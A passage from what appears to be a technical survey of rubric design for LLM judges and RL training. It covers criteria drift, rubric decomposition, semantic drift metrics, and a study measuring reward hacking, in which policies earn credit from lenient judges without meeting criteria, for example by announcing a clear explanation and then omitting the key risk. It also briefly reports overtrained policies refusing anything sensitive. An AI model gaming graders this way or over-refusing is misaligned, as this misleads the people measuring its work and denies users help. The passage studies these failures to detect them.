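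In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise the second possibility. They collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used a dietitian or tutor, and five language models. Each person and model wrote criteria for three prompts in one field, first from the prompt alone and again after reading three models' answers to it. The answers and the models' criteria date from August 2024.

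Some of the later criteria ruled out mistakes in the answers. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out both. Other criteria turned features of the answers into requirements. After one answer began by stating that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required every answer to state right away whether the product was a good choice.

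The dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or ease of understanding before reading the answers. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 1.4 about layout and 4.2 about ease of understanding. They may have always cared about plain language but not thought to mention it until they read some jargon. Or the answers may have drawn their attention to presentation and away from nutrition. In support of the second explanation, Szymanski and colleagues note that criteria on some other subjects became less common. For example, the average number about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. But these figures count only criteria that participants wrote or changed at each stage, and a dietitian who already had such a criterion had no reason to write it again.

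The language models showed clearer signs of overfitting. After reading the answers, they wrote criteria about what the answers contained, but not about what was missing or wrong. Some of these criteria contradicted the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a criterion for explaining how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, but a dietitian wanted answers to avoid that term. GPT-4o rewarded a hint that laid out the next steps in solving an equation, but a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step.

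Newer models with more detailed instructions might do better. The risk still matters for methods such as OnlineRubrics, which draw their new criteria from the answers.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any answers, then return later to look carefully for errors and omissions. They note that educators have long been advised to write a rubric before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues, however, point to teachers who revise their rubrics as they mark. The two practices are compatible if the teacher starts with a considered rubric and has a good reason for each change. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the earlier or later criteria produced more reliable scores.

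### How to tell them apart

Regrading can partly test whether a revision to the criteria was sound. After a break, people could regrade the first answers they assessed without seeing the original grades. If they return to their original standard, the revision was probably a passing reaction to a particular batch. Keeping the new standard wouldn't show that the revision was sound, because they may have lowered the standard to suit the model and then applied it consistently.

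A better test would have two groups start with the same criteria and grade answers from different models, one weak and one strong. The groups should end up with similar criteria if people are discovering what they want, but the group with the weak model should end up with looser ones if people are overfitting. Each group could then grade unseen answers from the other model, to check whether its revised criteria still matched its overall judgements. Unseen answers from the same model would be less informative, because they would probably share the quirks that shaped the criteria.

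Any such test must also allow for noise in people's grades. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds, and the researchers did not know it would be repeated. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that one person's rating had to change by more than about 4.4 points before it could count as a real change of opinion.

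The researchers gave qualities such as originality and feasibility much the same importance throughout, so a changed grade does not necessarily mean that their criteria changed. However, Zhang and colleagues supplied the list of qualities, and the researchers could not add to it.

The same experiment shows how noise and drift can mislead a developer. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model to the first round of ratings and used it to choose AI-generated ideas for the second round. The new selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. On average, nearly half of the AI-generated ideas were the same in both rounds, which limited the room for improvement. A study of criteria drift would need a similar control, such as a group that regrades answers without revising its criteria.

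### Principles from single replies

An older study shows how feedback on particular answers can make criteria more specific, sometimes too specific. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) had 14 industry professionals write principles for the prompts of two chatbots, one for planning holidays and one for planning meals. For one chatbot, participants saw a single reply at a time and wrote the principles themselves. For the other, they used the ConstitutionMaker tool, which showed three possible replies at each turn. Participants could praise, criticise or rewrite a reply, and a language model turned their feedback into a principle.

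Principles that participants wrote unaided were often too vague to affect the chatbot. One participant wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", but wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before suggesting a meal plan. With ConstitutionMaker, the principles were occasionally too narrow. Another participant liked that the holiday chatbot asked questions before making suggestions, and praised it for asking about the budget. The tool produced the principle "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", and the chatbot then asked only about the budget. The participant could tell from a single reply what they liked, but not how general the principle should be.

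Feedback on single turns also led to contradictions, with or without the tool. One participant wanted more hotels to choose from and wrote a principle requiring at least ten recommendations. Later, the same participant wanted a decisive answer and wrote a principle requiring exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between the two.

Participants wrote an average of 6.8 principles per chatbot with the tool and 4.4 without it, and 12 of the 14 preferred using it. They also felt that the principles they wrote with it guided the chatbot better, but Petridis and colleagues did not separately measure the quality of the replies.

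These criteria may not always have been the participants' own. Of the 40 principles that came from praise, 37 started from a reason the language model had suggested. One participant disliked a reply about pizzerias but couldn't explain why, then chose a suggested reason and called it "at least one of many potential reasons". The participant may have recognised the real reason or merely accepted a plausible one.

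### Learning criteria from comments

Experts often leave comments on drafts without ever writing down their criteria. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, try to recover the criteria from the comments:

1. A language model reads documents with comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion describes when it applies, what concern to raise, and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples.
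2. A model uses the rubric to predict what the expert wrote about a given passage, and lists the criteria it relied on.
3. A judge scores how well the predicted comment matches the real one, from 0 to 10.
4. A model revises the rubric in light of the mismatches. It can add, split, clarify, merge or remove criteria.

Yoshida and colleagues repeat the last three steps for ten rounds, keep the rubric that predicts best on a separate set of documents, and test it on unused documents. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine, including a new one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

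Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the final version. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a rubric at all rather than from refining it. Only two of the tasks used real human comments, and on those the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted the comments and judged them.

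For the other seven tasks, a language model generated comments from existing rubrics. For six of these, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubric with the original. A model rated each rubric from 0 to 10 for coverage (how many important criteria it included) and precision (how well it avoided unnecessary or inappropriate ones). Overall agreement is the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows how the ratings changed from the first draft to the final version.

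| Domain | Coverage | Precision | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Chemistry | +0.84 | +1.04 | +0.99 |
| Cybersecurity | +0.08 | −1.06 | −0.60 |
| Education | 0.00 | −0.72 | −0.46 |
| Health | +3.80 | −0.16 | +2.69 |
| Materials | +1.86 | −0.20 | +0.87 |
| Average | +1.17 | −0.19 | +0.62 |

Coverage improved in five domains and precision fell in four. Overall agreement rose in four domains but fell in cybersecurity and education, where refinement made the rubric less precise with almost no gain in coverage. Health accounts for more than half of the total gain in coverage. Without health, the average gain would be 0.64.

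Yoshida and colleagues also had a model use the rubrics to revise deliberately poor drafts. After three rounds of revision, the drafts met an average of 3.41 more of the original criteria without a rubric, 4.03 more with the first version of the rubric and 4.30 more with the final version. About three quarters of the difference between the two rubrics again came from health.

These results show that comments contain enough information to recover many of the criteria behind them, at least when those criteria already exist in writing. An expert's unwritten criteria may be harder to recover, especially if they change while the expert is commenting. The method fits a single rubric to all the comments, so it could blend an earlier standard with a later one.

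### Starting with criteria from the data

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses criteria drift with Attune, a tool that derives criteria from the whole set of records before the user starts grading. A language model compares pairs of records, such as two patients or two essays, and gives reasons for each verdict. Attune turns the reasons into criteria and finds scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It then writes rules describing what the records in each score group have in common, such as "unresponsive patients score 4". Users can move a record to another group, edit the criteria and rules, or describe a change in words, and Attune rescores the records to fit.

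Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation each used Attune on one task for 35 to 40 minutes. Five of them added one or two criteria, and five removed one to three. An emergency surgeon added the patient's age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. After this first check of the criteria, participants rarely returned to them and spent most of their time adjusting scores and rules. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4.0 out of 5.

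The criteria seem to have changed less than they did with EvalGen, possibly because EvalGen suggests criteria from the prompt alone, whereas Attune's already reflect the records. A participant who scored student essays said that without a rubric, or with one written in advance, it was easy to be harsh on the first few. But participants may also have accepted Attune's criteria because they looked plausible. The study had no comparison group, so these explanations cannot be separated.

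Some participants added a criterion, saw that no record met it, and concluded that Attune's list was complete. This is weak evidence of completeness, because Attune can only find features that appear in the records. A criterion that no current record meets may matter in the next batch.

Chopra and colleagues also compared Attune's scores with experts' scores on three datasets. The table shows how often they matched exactly.

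| Feedback given to Attune | Patient triage | Student essays | Product searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 18% | 56% |
| One correct example per score | 63% | 43% | 57% |
| The dataset's written guidelines | 86% | 58% | 62% |

Written guidelines helped more than a handful of examples did on all three datasets, although Chopra and colleagues had to match the guidelines to Attune's criteria by hand. This supports Szymanski and colleagues' advice to have experts first write down what they know. Criteria drawn only from the data can miss standards that experts already have.

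### From grading to training

None of these studies trained a policy on the revised criteria. Shankar and colleagues used them to check outputs, and Chopra and colleagues used them to score records. Szymanski and colleagues only collected criteria. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings they collected to select ideas. Petridis and colleagues put their principles into a chatbot's prompt, and Yoshida and colleagues used their rubrics to predict comments and revise drafts.

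A late revision would be harder to correct for in training than in ordinary grading. A teacher who changes a marking scheme can regrade earlier assignments, and a developer can rescore old rollouts, but the policy has already learned from the old scores. To undo that, the developer has to return to an earlier copy of the policy or train it further under the new criterion.

Overfitted criteria would also affect what the policy learns next. Suppose a policy writes four outputs for the tweet task, each with three entities, and the only criterion concerns proper nouns. The table compares the strict version of this criterion with the looser one that two EvalGen participants came to prefer, using the advantage formula from earlier.

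| Output | Proper nouns | Advantage if all three must be proper nouns | Advantage if most must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| B | 2 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| C | 2 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| D | 1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The strict criterion scores A above the rest. The looser one gives outputs like D a lower score but scores A and B the same, so the policy gets no extra reward for fixing the last entity. Once every output has at least two proper nouns, they all score the same, which causes advantage collapse.

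The looser version could still be useful early in training. If no output had three proper nouns, the strict criterion would fail them all, while the looser one could separate outputs with two from those with one. Lowering the standard to suit the model can therefore help for a while, even if it misrepresents what the graders want, as long as someone raises it again later.

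## Clarifying vague criteria and checking that their meaning survives

A criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" leaves the judge to decide what counts as clear. A developer can have a model split the criterion into narrower ones or reword it to rule out some interpretations. Either change can make the judge's verdicts more consistent, but the new wording may no longer reward what the criterion's author intended.

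### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta introduced Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. It works as follows:

1. A rubric generator reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first rubric.
2. A judge checks each criterion against the eight answers. If more than two answers meet it, the generator writes two narrower criteria.
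3. One filter discards criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama 3-8B, over answers from GPT-4o. Another discards criteria that contradict an existing one or largely repeat it.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the filters have rejected about 15 proposals.
5. A formula sets the weights.

The rubrics for JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20. RRD does all this before training starts, but a developer could run the same steps during training on the policy's own answers.

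The filters and weights follow from a ceiling on the probability that a rubric prefers the worse of two answers:

$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ contains the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how large the criteria's errors are and how often they coincide. A criterion that favours the worse answer has a negative $\mu$ and raises the ceiling, so RRD is designed to remove such criteria.

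Adding criteria helps much less if they make the same mistakes. For $m$ equally good criteria with equal weights, where every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the exponent is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Using 20 criteria instead of one makes the exponent 20 times as large if the criteria's errors are independent, but only 1.9 times as large if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

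$\mu$ is unknown without human labels, so RRD bases the weights on the correlations alone, with $w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two of them have a correlation of 0.96, and the third is independent. The weights are then in the ratio 0.71 : 0.71 : 1. Together, the two near-copies count 1.43 times as much as the independent criterion, instead of twice as much, so the formula reduces double counting but does not remove it.

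### How well the finer criteria work

Shen and colleagues tested whether rubrics helped a judge choose the better of two answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. PPE contains about 10,000 pairs of answers labelled with human preferences.

| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1-405B | PPE, Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
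| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights based on correlations | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone did worse than no rubric. RRD did best in all four columns, but part of its success came from the sample answers. When GPT-4o supplied all eight sample answers, RRD's JudgeBench score fell from 73.3 to 62.3. Many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, so some of the gain may come from correct answers in Gemini 2.5 Pro's samples.

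RRD also helped in training. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by up to 160 per cent with RRD's rubrics, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with simpler ones. These figures are hard to compare because each run measured reward with its own rubric. RRD keeps splitting criteria until few answers meet them, so its scores probably start lower and have more room to rise.

The comparison is fairer on two shared benchmarks. On BiGGen Bench, which covers a wide range of tasks, the model scored 77.9 before training, 79.2 after training with ordinary model-written rubrics and 82.8 with RRD. On HealthBench Hard, the corresponding scores were 55.9, 59.3 and 61.7.

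In an outside test reported in *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results for RRD. They reran it on 3,785 pairs of programs that people had compared. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, agreed with people's choices 60.4 per cent of the time when it gave one overall verdict. With RRD, agreement fell to 55.0 per cent when a model chose the weights and 51.6 per cent when the correlation formula did. RRD scores each program separately. When the judge instead compared the two programs directly on each criterion, agreement rose to 61.8 per cent, so the way the judge used the criteria mattered more than the weights.

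### What splitting can lose

Suppose the prompt is "I take a daily aspirin for my heart. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" The rubric requires an answer that "explains the risks clearly", and a model splits this into four criteria, each worth a quarter of the score.

Answer A lists five side effects of ibuprofen, from indigestion to stomach bleeding, and says how common each one is. It doesn't mention the aspirin. Answer B starts by warning that taking the two together makes stomach bleeding more likely and may weaken aspirin's protection of the heart. It advises asking a pharmacist before combining them.

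| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Names at least three side effects | yes | no |
| Says how common each one is | yes | no |
| Mentions stomach bleeding | yes | yes |
| Explains any medical terms | yes | yes |
| **Score from the four parts** | **1** | **0.5** |
| Explains the risks clearly | no | yes |

Each criterion is reasonable, but together they favour the answer that leaves out the main danger. A fifth criterion about aspirin would fix this case without restoring the general requirement that the most important risk stand out, which depends on how the parts of an answer fit together.

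One remedy is to keep the original criterion and give it half the points, much as *RuACT* does when it adds a finer criterion. Answer A would then score 0.5 and Answer B 0.75. But the judge would still have to interpret "clearly".

Shen and colleagues publish examples of similar losses. In one, a user wants the shortest possible sales email. The first rubric sets a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30 criteria, including ones that reward an analogy, a case study, statistics, a free audit and details of the technology. One criterion still rewards concise language, but an email that met the other 29 could hardly be short.

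For a question about a skill that could earn a lot of money within six months, the final rubric drops the instruction to penalise unrealistic earnings claims. For a question about Greek thought and science, the first rubric included a warning against attributing modern ideas such as peer review to the Greeks. The final rubric omits that warning and rewards answers that link Greek debate to peer review, although such a link need not be false.

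RRD's filter may be partly why the word limit was lost, because it discards criteria that favour the weaker model, which may well write shorter answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity, caution or a refusal, and recommend switching it off in those cases. They also warn that repeated splitting can produce criteria about quirks of the sample answers. In one example, a simple question about how many apples are left ends up with criteria that reward imaginative storytelling.

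### Checking the parts against the whole

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTS-Hybrid, a method that also splits broad criteria. A model must approve the meaning of each split before it is tested on answers. The model rejects parts that are vague, irrelevant or redundant, and sets of parts that fail to cover what the parent criterion required.

Two judges then apply the surviving parts to six sample answers of strong, medium and weak quality. The method chooses the set that separates these answers well, with little disagreement between the judges and little overlap between criteria. Finally, a model checks the whole rubric for missing requirements, including explicit limits in the prompt.

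When Qian and colleagues chose rubric revisions solely by how well the revisions worked on the sample answers, without checking their meaning, 17.8 per cent of those chosen were invalid. Checking meaning first reduced this to zero, but only because the same check defined which revisions were invalid.

The effect on the judges' choices is better evidence. Removing the check on meaning from ARTS-Hybrid lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 14 points. Removing the test on sample answers lowered accuracy on three, by at most 6 points, and raised it slightly on the fourth.

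Seeing the broader criteria that a specific criterion came from can also help a judge understand it. Qian and colleagues edited good answers to break known criteria, then asked two judges to identify exactly which ones were broken. The judges did better in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 points, when they saw the broader criteria alongside each specific one. Replacing the broader criteria with unrelated ones lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the benefit did not come merely from a longer prompt.

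The gains in training were small. Qwen3-4B scored 38.1 on HealthBench before training, 38.3 after training with the dataset's own rubrics, and 38.9 after training with those from ARTS-Hybrid. The dataset's rubrics gave different scores to the rollouts in more groups but produced the weaker policy, which is further evidence that separating answers is not enough to make a rubric good for training. Qian and colleagues also applied RRD's weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, and accuracy fell by 1.0 point with one judge and rose by 0.3 with the other.

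### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

A developer can clarify a criterion's wording instead of splitting it. Several judges apply the rubric to the same answers, and a criterion they disagree on is probably ambiguous. This requires no human labels, so it would be practical to repeat throughout training. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clarifying criteria this way brings judges into closer agreement with people.

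They used three datasets that already had human ratings:

- SummEval has news summaries, which three experts rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Han and Kim used 400.
- The HealthBench dataset has medical conversations, for which physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion. Han and Kim used 1,000.
- USR Topical-Chat has replies in conversations, which three people rated on six qualities. Han and Kim used 360.

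The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim started with 75 criteria, some of which Claude Opus 5.5 had made by splitting the original rubrics. The judges applied them to a fifth of the data, and for each criterion Han and Kim calculated how often the ten pairs of judges disagreed.

Opus then rewrote each of the 23 most disputed criteria once, after reading the answers the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. It had no access to human ratings. Where possible, the new wording came with examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

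Any rewrite might make judges agree more, especially if it adds examples. As a control, Opus followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 criteria drawn at random from the rest. The judges then scored the remaining four fifths of the data under six versions of the rubrics, which took 129,770 requests. Han and Kim had fixed their hypotheses and tests before this stage.

The table shows how agreement changed, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so figures in the last column are comparable only within a row.

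| Dataset | Among judges, compared with the original rubric | Among judges, compared with random rewrites | With people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

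On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with each other, while random rewrites did not, so disagreement was a good guide to ambiguous wording. The experiment did not detect any improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts, though the interval allows for a small gain or loss.

The other two datasets showed no clear effect. The gain among judges on USR was below the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest meaningful change. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench looks significant by itself, but not after correcting for the nine comparisons in the table.

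These null results are weak evidence against the method. On HealthBench, Opus rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria. Those five applied to 15 per cent of the test cases, and none came with examples. On USR, the judges already agreed on several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

On all three datasets, random rewrites gave slightly better agreement with people than rewrites of disputed criteria, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, but every interval included zero. Splitting the SummEval rubric into a list lowered agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.556 before any criteria were rewritten.

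### Why judges can agree on the wrong reading

Suppose a rubric asks five judges whether a summary is "relevant". Three think a relevant summary includes all the main points, which is what the experts meant, and two think it includes nothing off the subject. Four of the ten pairs of judges therefore interpret the word the same way.

Now suppose an editor rewrites the criterion to say "contains no irrelevant detail". If all five judges follow the new wording, all ten pairs of judges share a reading, but the number of judges who read the criterion as the experts did falls from three to zero. If the editor had chosen the other reading, that number would have risen to five. The judges' disagreement shows that the original criterion can be read in more than one way, but not which reading the experts had in mind.

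The editor is also likely to choose a reading typical of language models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks covering eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 to 66 per cent as much as people agreed with one another. Most of this gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer.

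Adding judges doesn't solve this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combined scores from several judges moved towards the judges' shared standard, which differed from the human one. In Han and Kim's experiment, the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have made them more likely to read the criteria the same way.

Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what each criterion should mean. In the example above, a few summaries that include every main point but also go off topic would be enough to tell the two readings apart.

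### Three causes of semantic drift

Semantic drift is a change in what a criterion rewards in practice. It differs from the criteria drift of human graders because it can happen while the developer's aims stay the same.

Whether an answer earns points depends on the wording of the criterion, the judge that applies it and the answer itself. A change in any of these can cause drift.

| What changes | Example | How to isolate the effect |
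|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Explains the risks clearly" becomes "names at least three side effects" | Have one judge mark the same answers with both versions |
| The judge | A judge that learns during training starts to reward long lists of risks | Have the old and new judges mark the same answers with the same wording |
| The answers | The policy learns to announce that it will explain the risks clearly, then doesn't | Compare the judge's marks on new answers with people's marks |

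Freezing the judge rules out only the second cause. Shan and Shao divide the causes slightly differently, treating a change in the judge as one cause and separating two kinds of change in the answers. In the first kind, the policy improves, and the criterion is applied to answers unlike those it was written for. For example, "factually accurate" works differently as a criterion when most answers are accurate than when most are wrong. In the second kind, the policy satisfies the criterion's wording but defeats its purpose.

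Their example of the second kind comes from Constitutional AI, where policies trained too hard on the principles produced stock phrases and overly harsh replies. The principles had not changed, but in practice they came to reward refusing anything sensitive.

Shan and Shao also cite EvoLM, whose criteria moved from general accuracy towards stating the expected answer. They attribute this shift to changes in the policy's answers, but the wording changed too. They call such drift intentional. It may be an improvement if the stated answers are correct.

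### Measuring drift with a fixed set of answers

To measure drift, Shan and Shao propose keeping a varied set of reference answers and marking them again as training proceeds. For criterion $c$ at step $t$, the drift is

$$\mathrm{Drift}(c,t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the set of marks the reference answers received at the start, and $s_t$ is the set they received at step $t$. The correlation can be Spearman's, which compares the order of the answers. Drift is 0 if the order stays the same and 2 if it reverses. If drift rose a lot, the developer would regenerate the rubric or ask people to review it. Shan and Shao have not tested the metric and leave its validation to future work.

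Suppose a developer has ten reference answers about aspirin and ibuprofen. At step 500, the criterion "explains the risks clearly" becomes "names the risks and says how common each one is". With the same judge, answers C, F and J, which contain long lists of side effects, now rank higher.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
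| Rank at step 500 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so Spearman's correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{10 \times (10^2 - 1)} = 0.85$$

The drift is therefore 0.15. Half of it comes from one answer, J, whose rise contributes 9 of the 24 directly and another 3 by pushing G, H and I down one place each. Ten answers are too few for a reliable figure.

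The developer also needs to know how much the marks vary when the wording stays the same. If the judge marks the ten answers twice with the original wording and the two sets of marks correlate at 0.90, random variation could account for most of the 0.15.

Even a reliable figure would not show whether the change was good, because the metric uses the first version as the standard and so counts correcting a bad criterion as drift. If doctors also ranked C, F and J higher than the original criterion did, the new wording brought the judge's ranking closer to theirs. Human marks for the same ten answers would show whether the new wording was better, and Shan and Shao suggest using such marks as an anchor.

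Correlation also doesn't detect changes that affect every answer equally. If a judge becomes more lenient and adds 10 points to every mark, the measured drift is zero, although answers that used to fail may now pass. With yes-or-no criteria, the correlation can be undefined. This happens if five of the ten reference answers pass at the start and all ten pass later, because the later marks don't vary.

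### Answers unlike any in the set

A larger problem arises when the policy starts writing a kind of answer that is missing from the reference set. Suppose the original wording and the judge stay fixed, but by step 500 the policy begins every answer with "Here is a clear explanation of the risks", followed by a list that leaves out the danger of combining the two drugs. The judge would pass all eight rollouts, while a doctor would pass only two.

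None of the ten reference answers begins this way, so the judge gives them the same marks as before and the drift is zero. Yet the criterion now rewards an empty promise in six of eight answers.

A bigger reference set would not help if the policy's new habit were still missing from it. If the wording and the judge are fixed and the judge marks consistently, the metric must be zero whatever the policy writes. It can therefore detect two of the three causes of drift that Shan and Shao list, changes in the wording and changes in the judge, but not drift that comes only from the policy's answers.

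Adding the eight new answers to the set is not enough by itself, because the drift would still be zero. The new answers have no marks from the start of training, but the developer could get equivalent ones by having the original judge mark them using the original wording. Neither the judge nor the wording has changed in this example, so the new answers would get the same marks both times.

Comparing the judge's marks with the doctor's does reveal the problem, because the judge passes six answers that the doctor would fail. Shan and Shao suggest a similar comparison between rubric scores and human preferences as a separate test for reward hacking. People would have to mark new answers as the policy changes, which is the work that automatic clarification was supposed to avoid. A developer could reduce that work by asking people to mark only a small random sample of recent answers every few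 hundred steps.

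## Rising scores and worsening answers

The policy that promises a clear explanation and then leaves out the main danger is an invented example, but real policies learn similar behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how much of the rise in rubric scores comes from better answers and how much from reward hacking.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own static rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with the same training settings. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel was not used in training, so a gap between its scores and the judge's must come from how the judge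 applied the criteria.

### Credit for criteria the answers do not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps to find newly credited criteria, which the judge now passed but had failed 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

In this invented example, the policy answers the prompt about yellowing basil at steps 100 and 125.

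| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel members who pass it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names overwatering | 5 | fail | pass | 3 |
| Explains how wet soil harms roots | 4 | fail | pass | 0 |
| Mentions lack of nitrogen as another cause | 3 | fail | pass | 1 |
| Stays under 150 words | 2 | pass | pass | 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and worth 12 points in total. The whole panel rejects only the one about roots, worth 4 points, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33 per cent. Requiring every panel member to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious. If two rejections were enough, the criterion about nitrogen would also count and the rate would be 58 per cent.

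With the weak judge, the panel rejected a growing share of what the policy seemed to have just learned. This rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Using a bigger policy did not help. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

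The rate can rise even if the judge keeps making mistakes at the same pace, because those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits once the policy runs out of criteria it can really learn to meet. But scores on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, suggest that the answers did get worse. The weak-judge medical policy improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, but with further training it slipped to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-judge policy reached 31.9 and was still at 31.6 at step 450.

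A judge's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of the damage it can do. Measured against the panel's majority, the weak judge wrongly passed 10 per cent of criteria on medical answers from the untrained policy, and the strong judge 5 per cent. Yet across the four runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong judge. Training makes the policy write more of whatever the judge wrongly passes, so a modest difference between judges grows.

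The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. So some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

### Three kinds of mistake

GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented and use the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with a daily aspirin.

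| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Warns of stomach bleeding and of weaker protection for the heart | Warns only of stomach bleeding |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen can weaken aspirin's effect | Says to take care when mixing medicines |
| Accepting a related point | 29.4% | Names stomach bleeding as a danger | Names an upset stomach |

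The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A third of the mistakes came from criteria that required two things when the answer had only one. Splitting such criteria, as Recursive Rubric Decomposition does, should prevent many of these mistakes. It would not prevent the other two kinds, because even when a criterion asks for a single thing, a judge can infer that it is met or accept a loose match.

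### A warning signal that needs no panel

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric $C$ in front of it. The gap compares how likely it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

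$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

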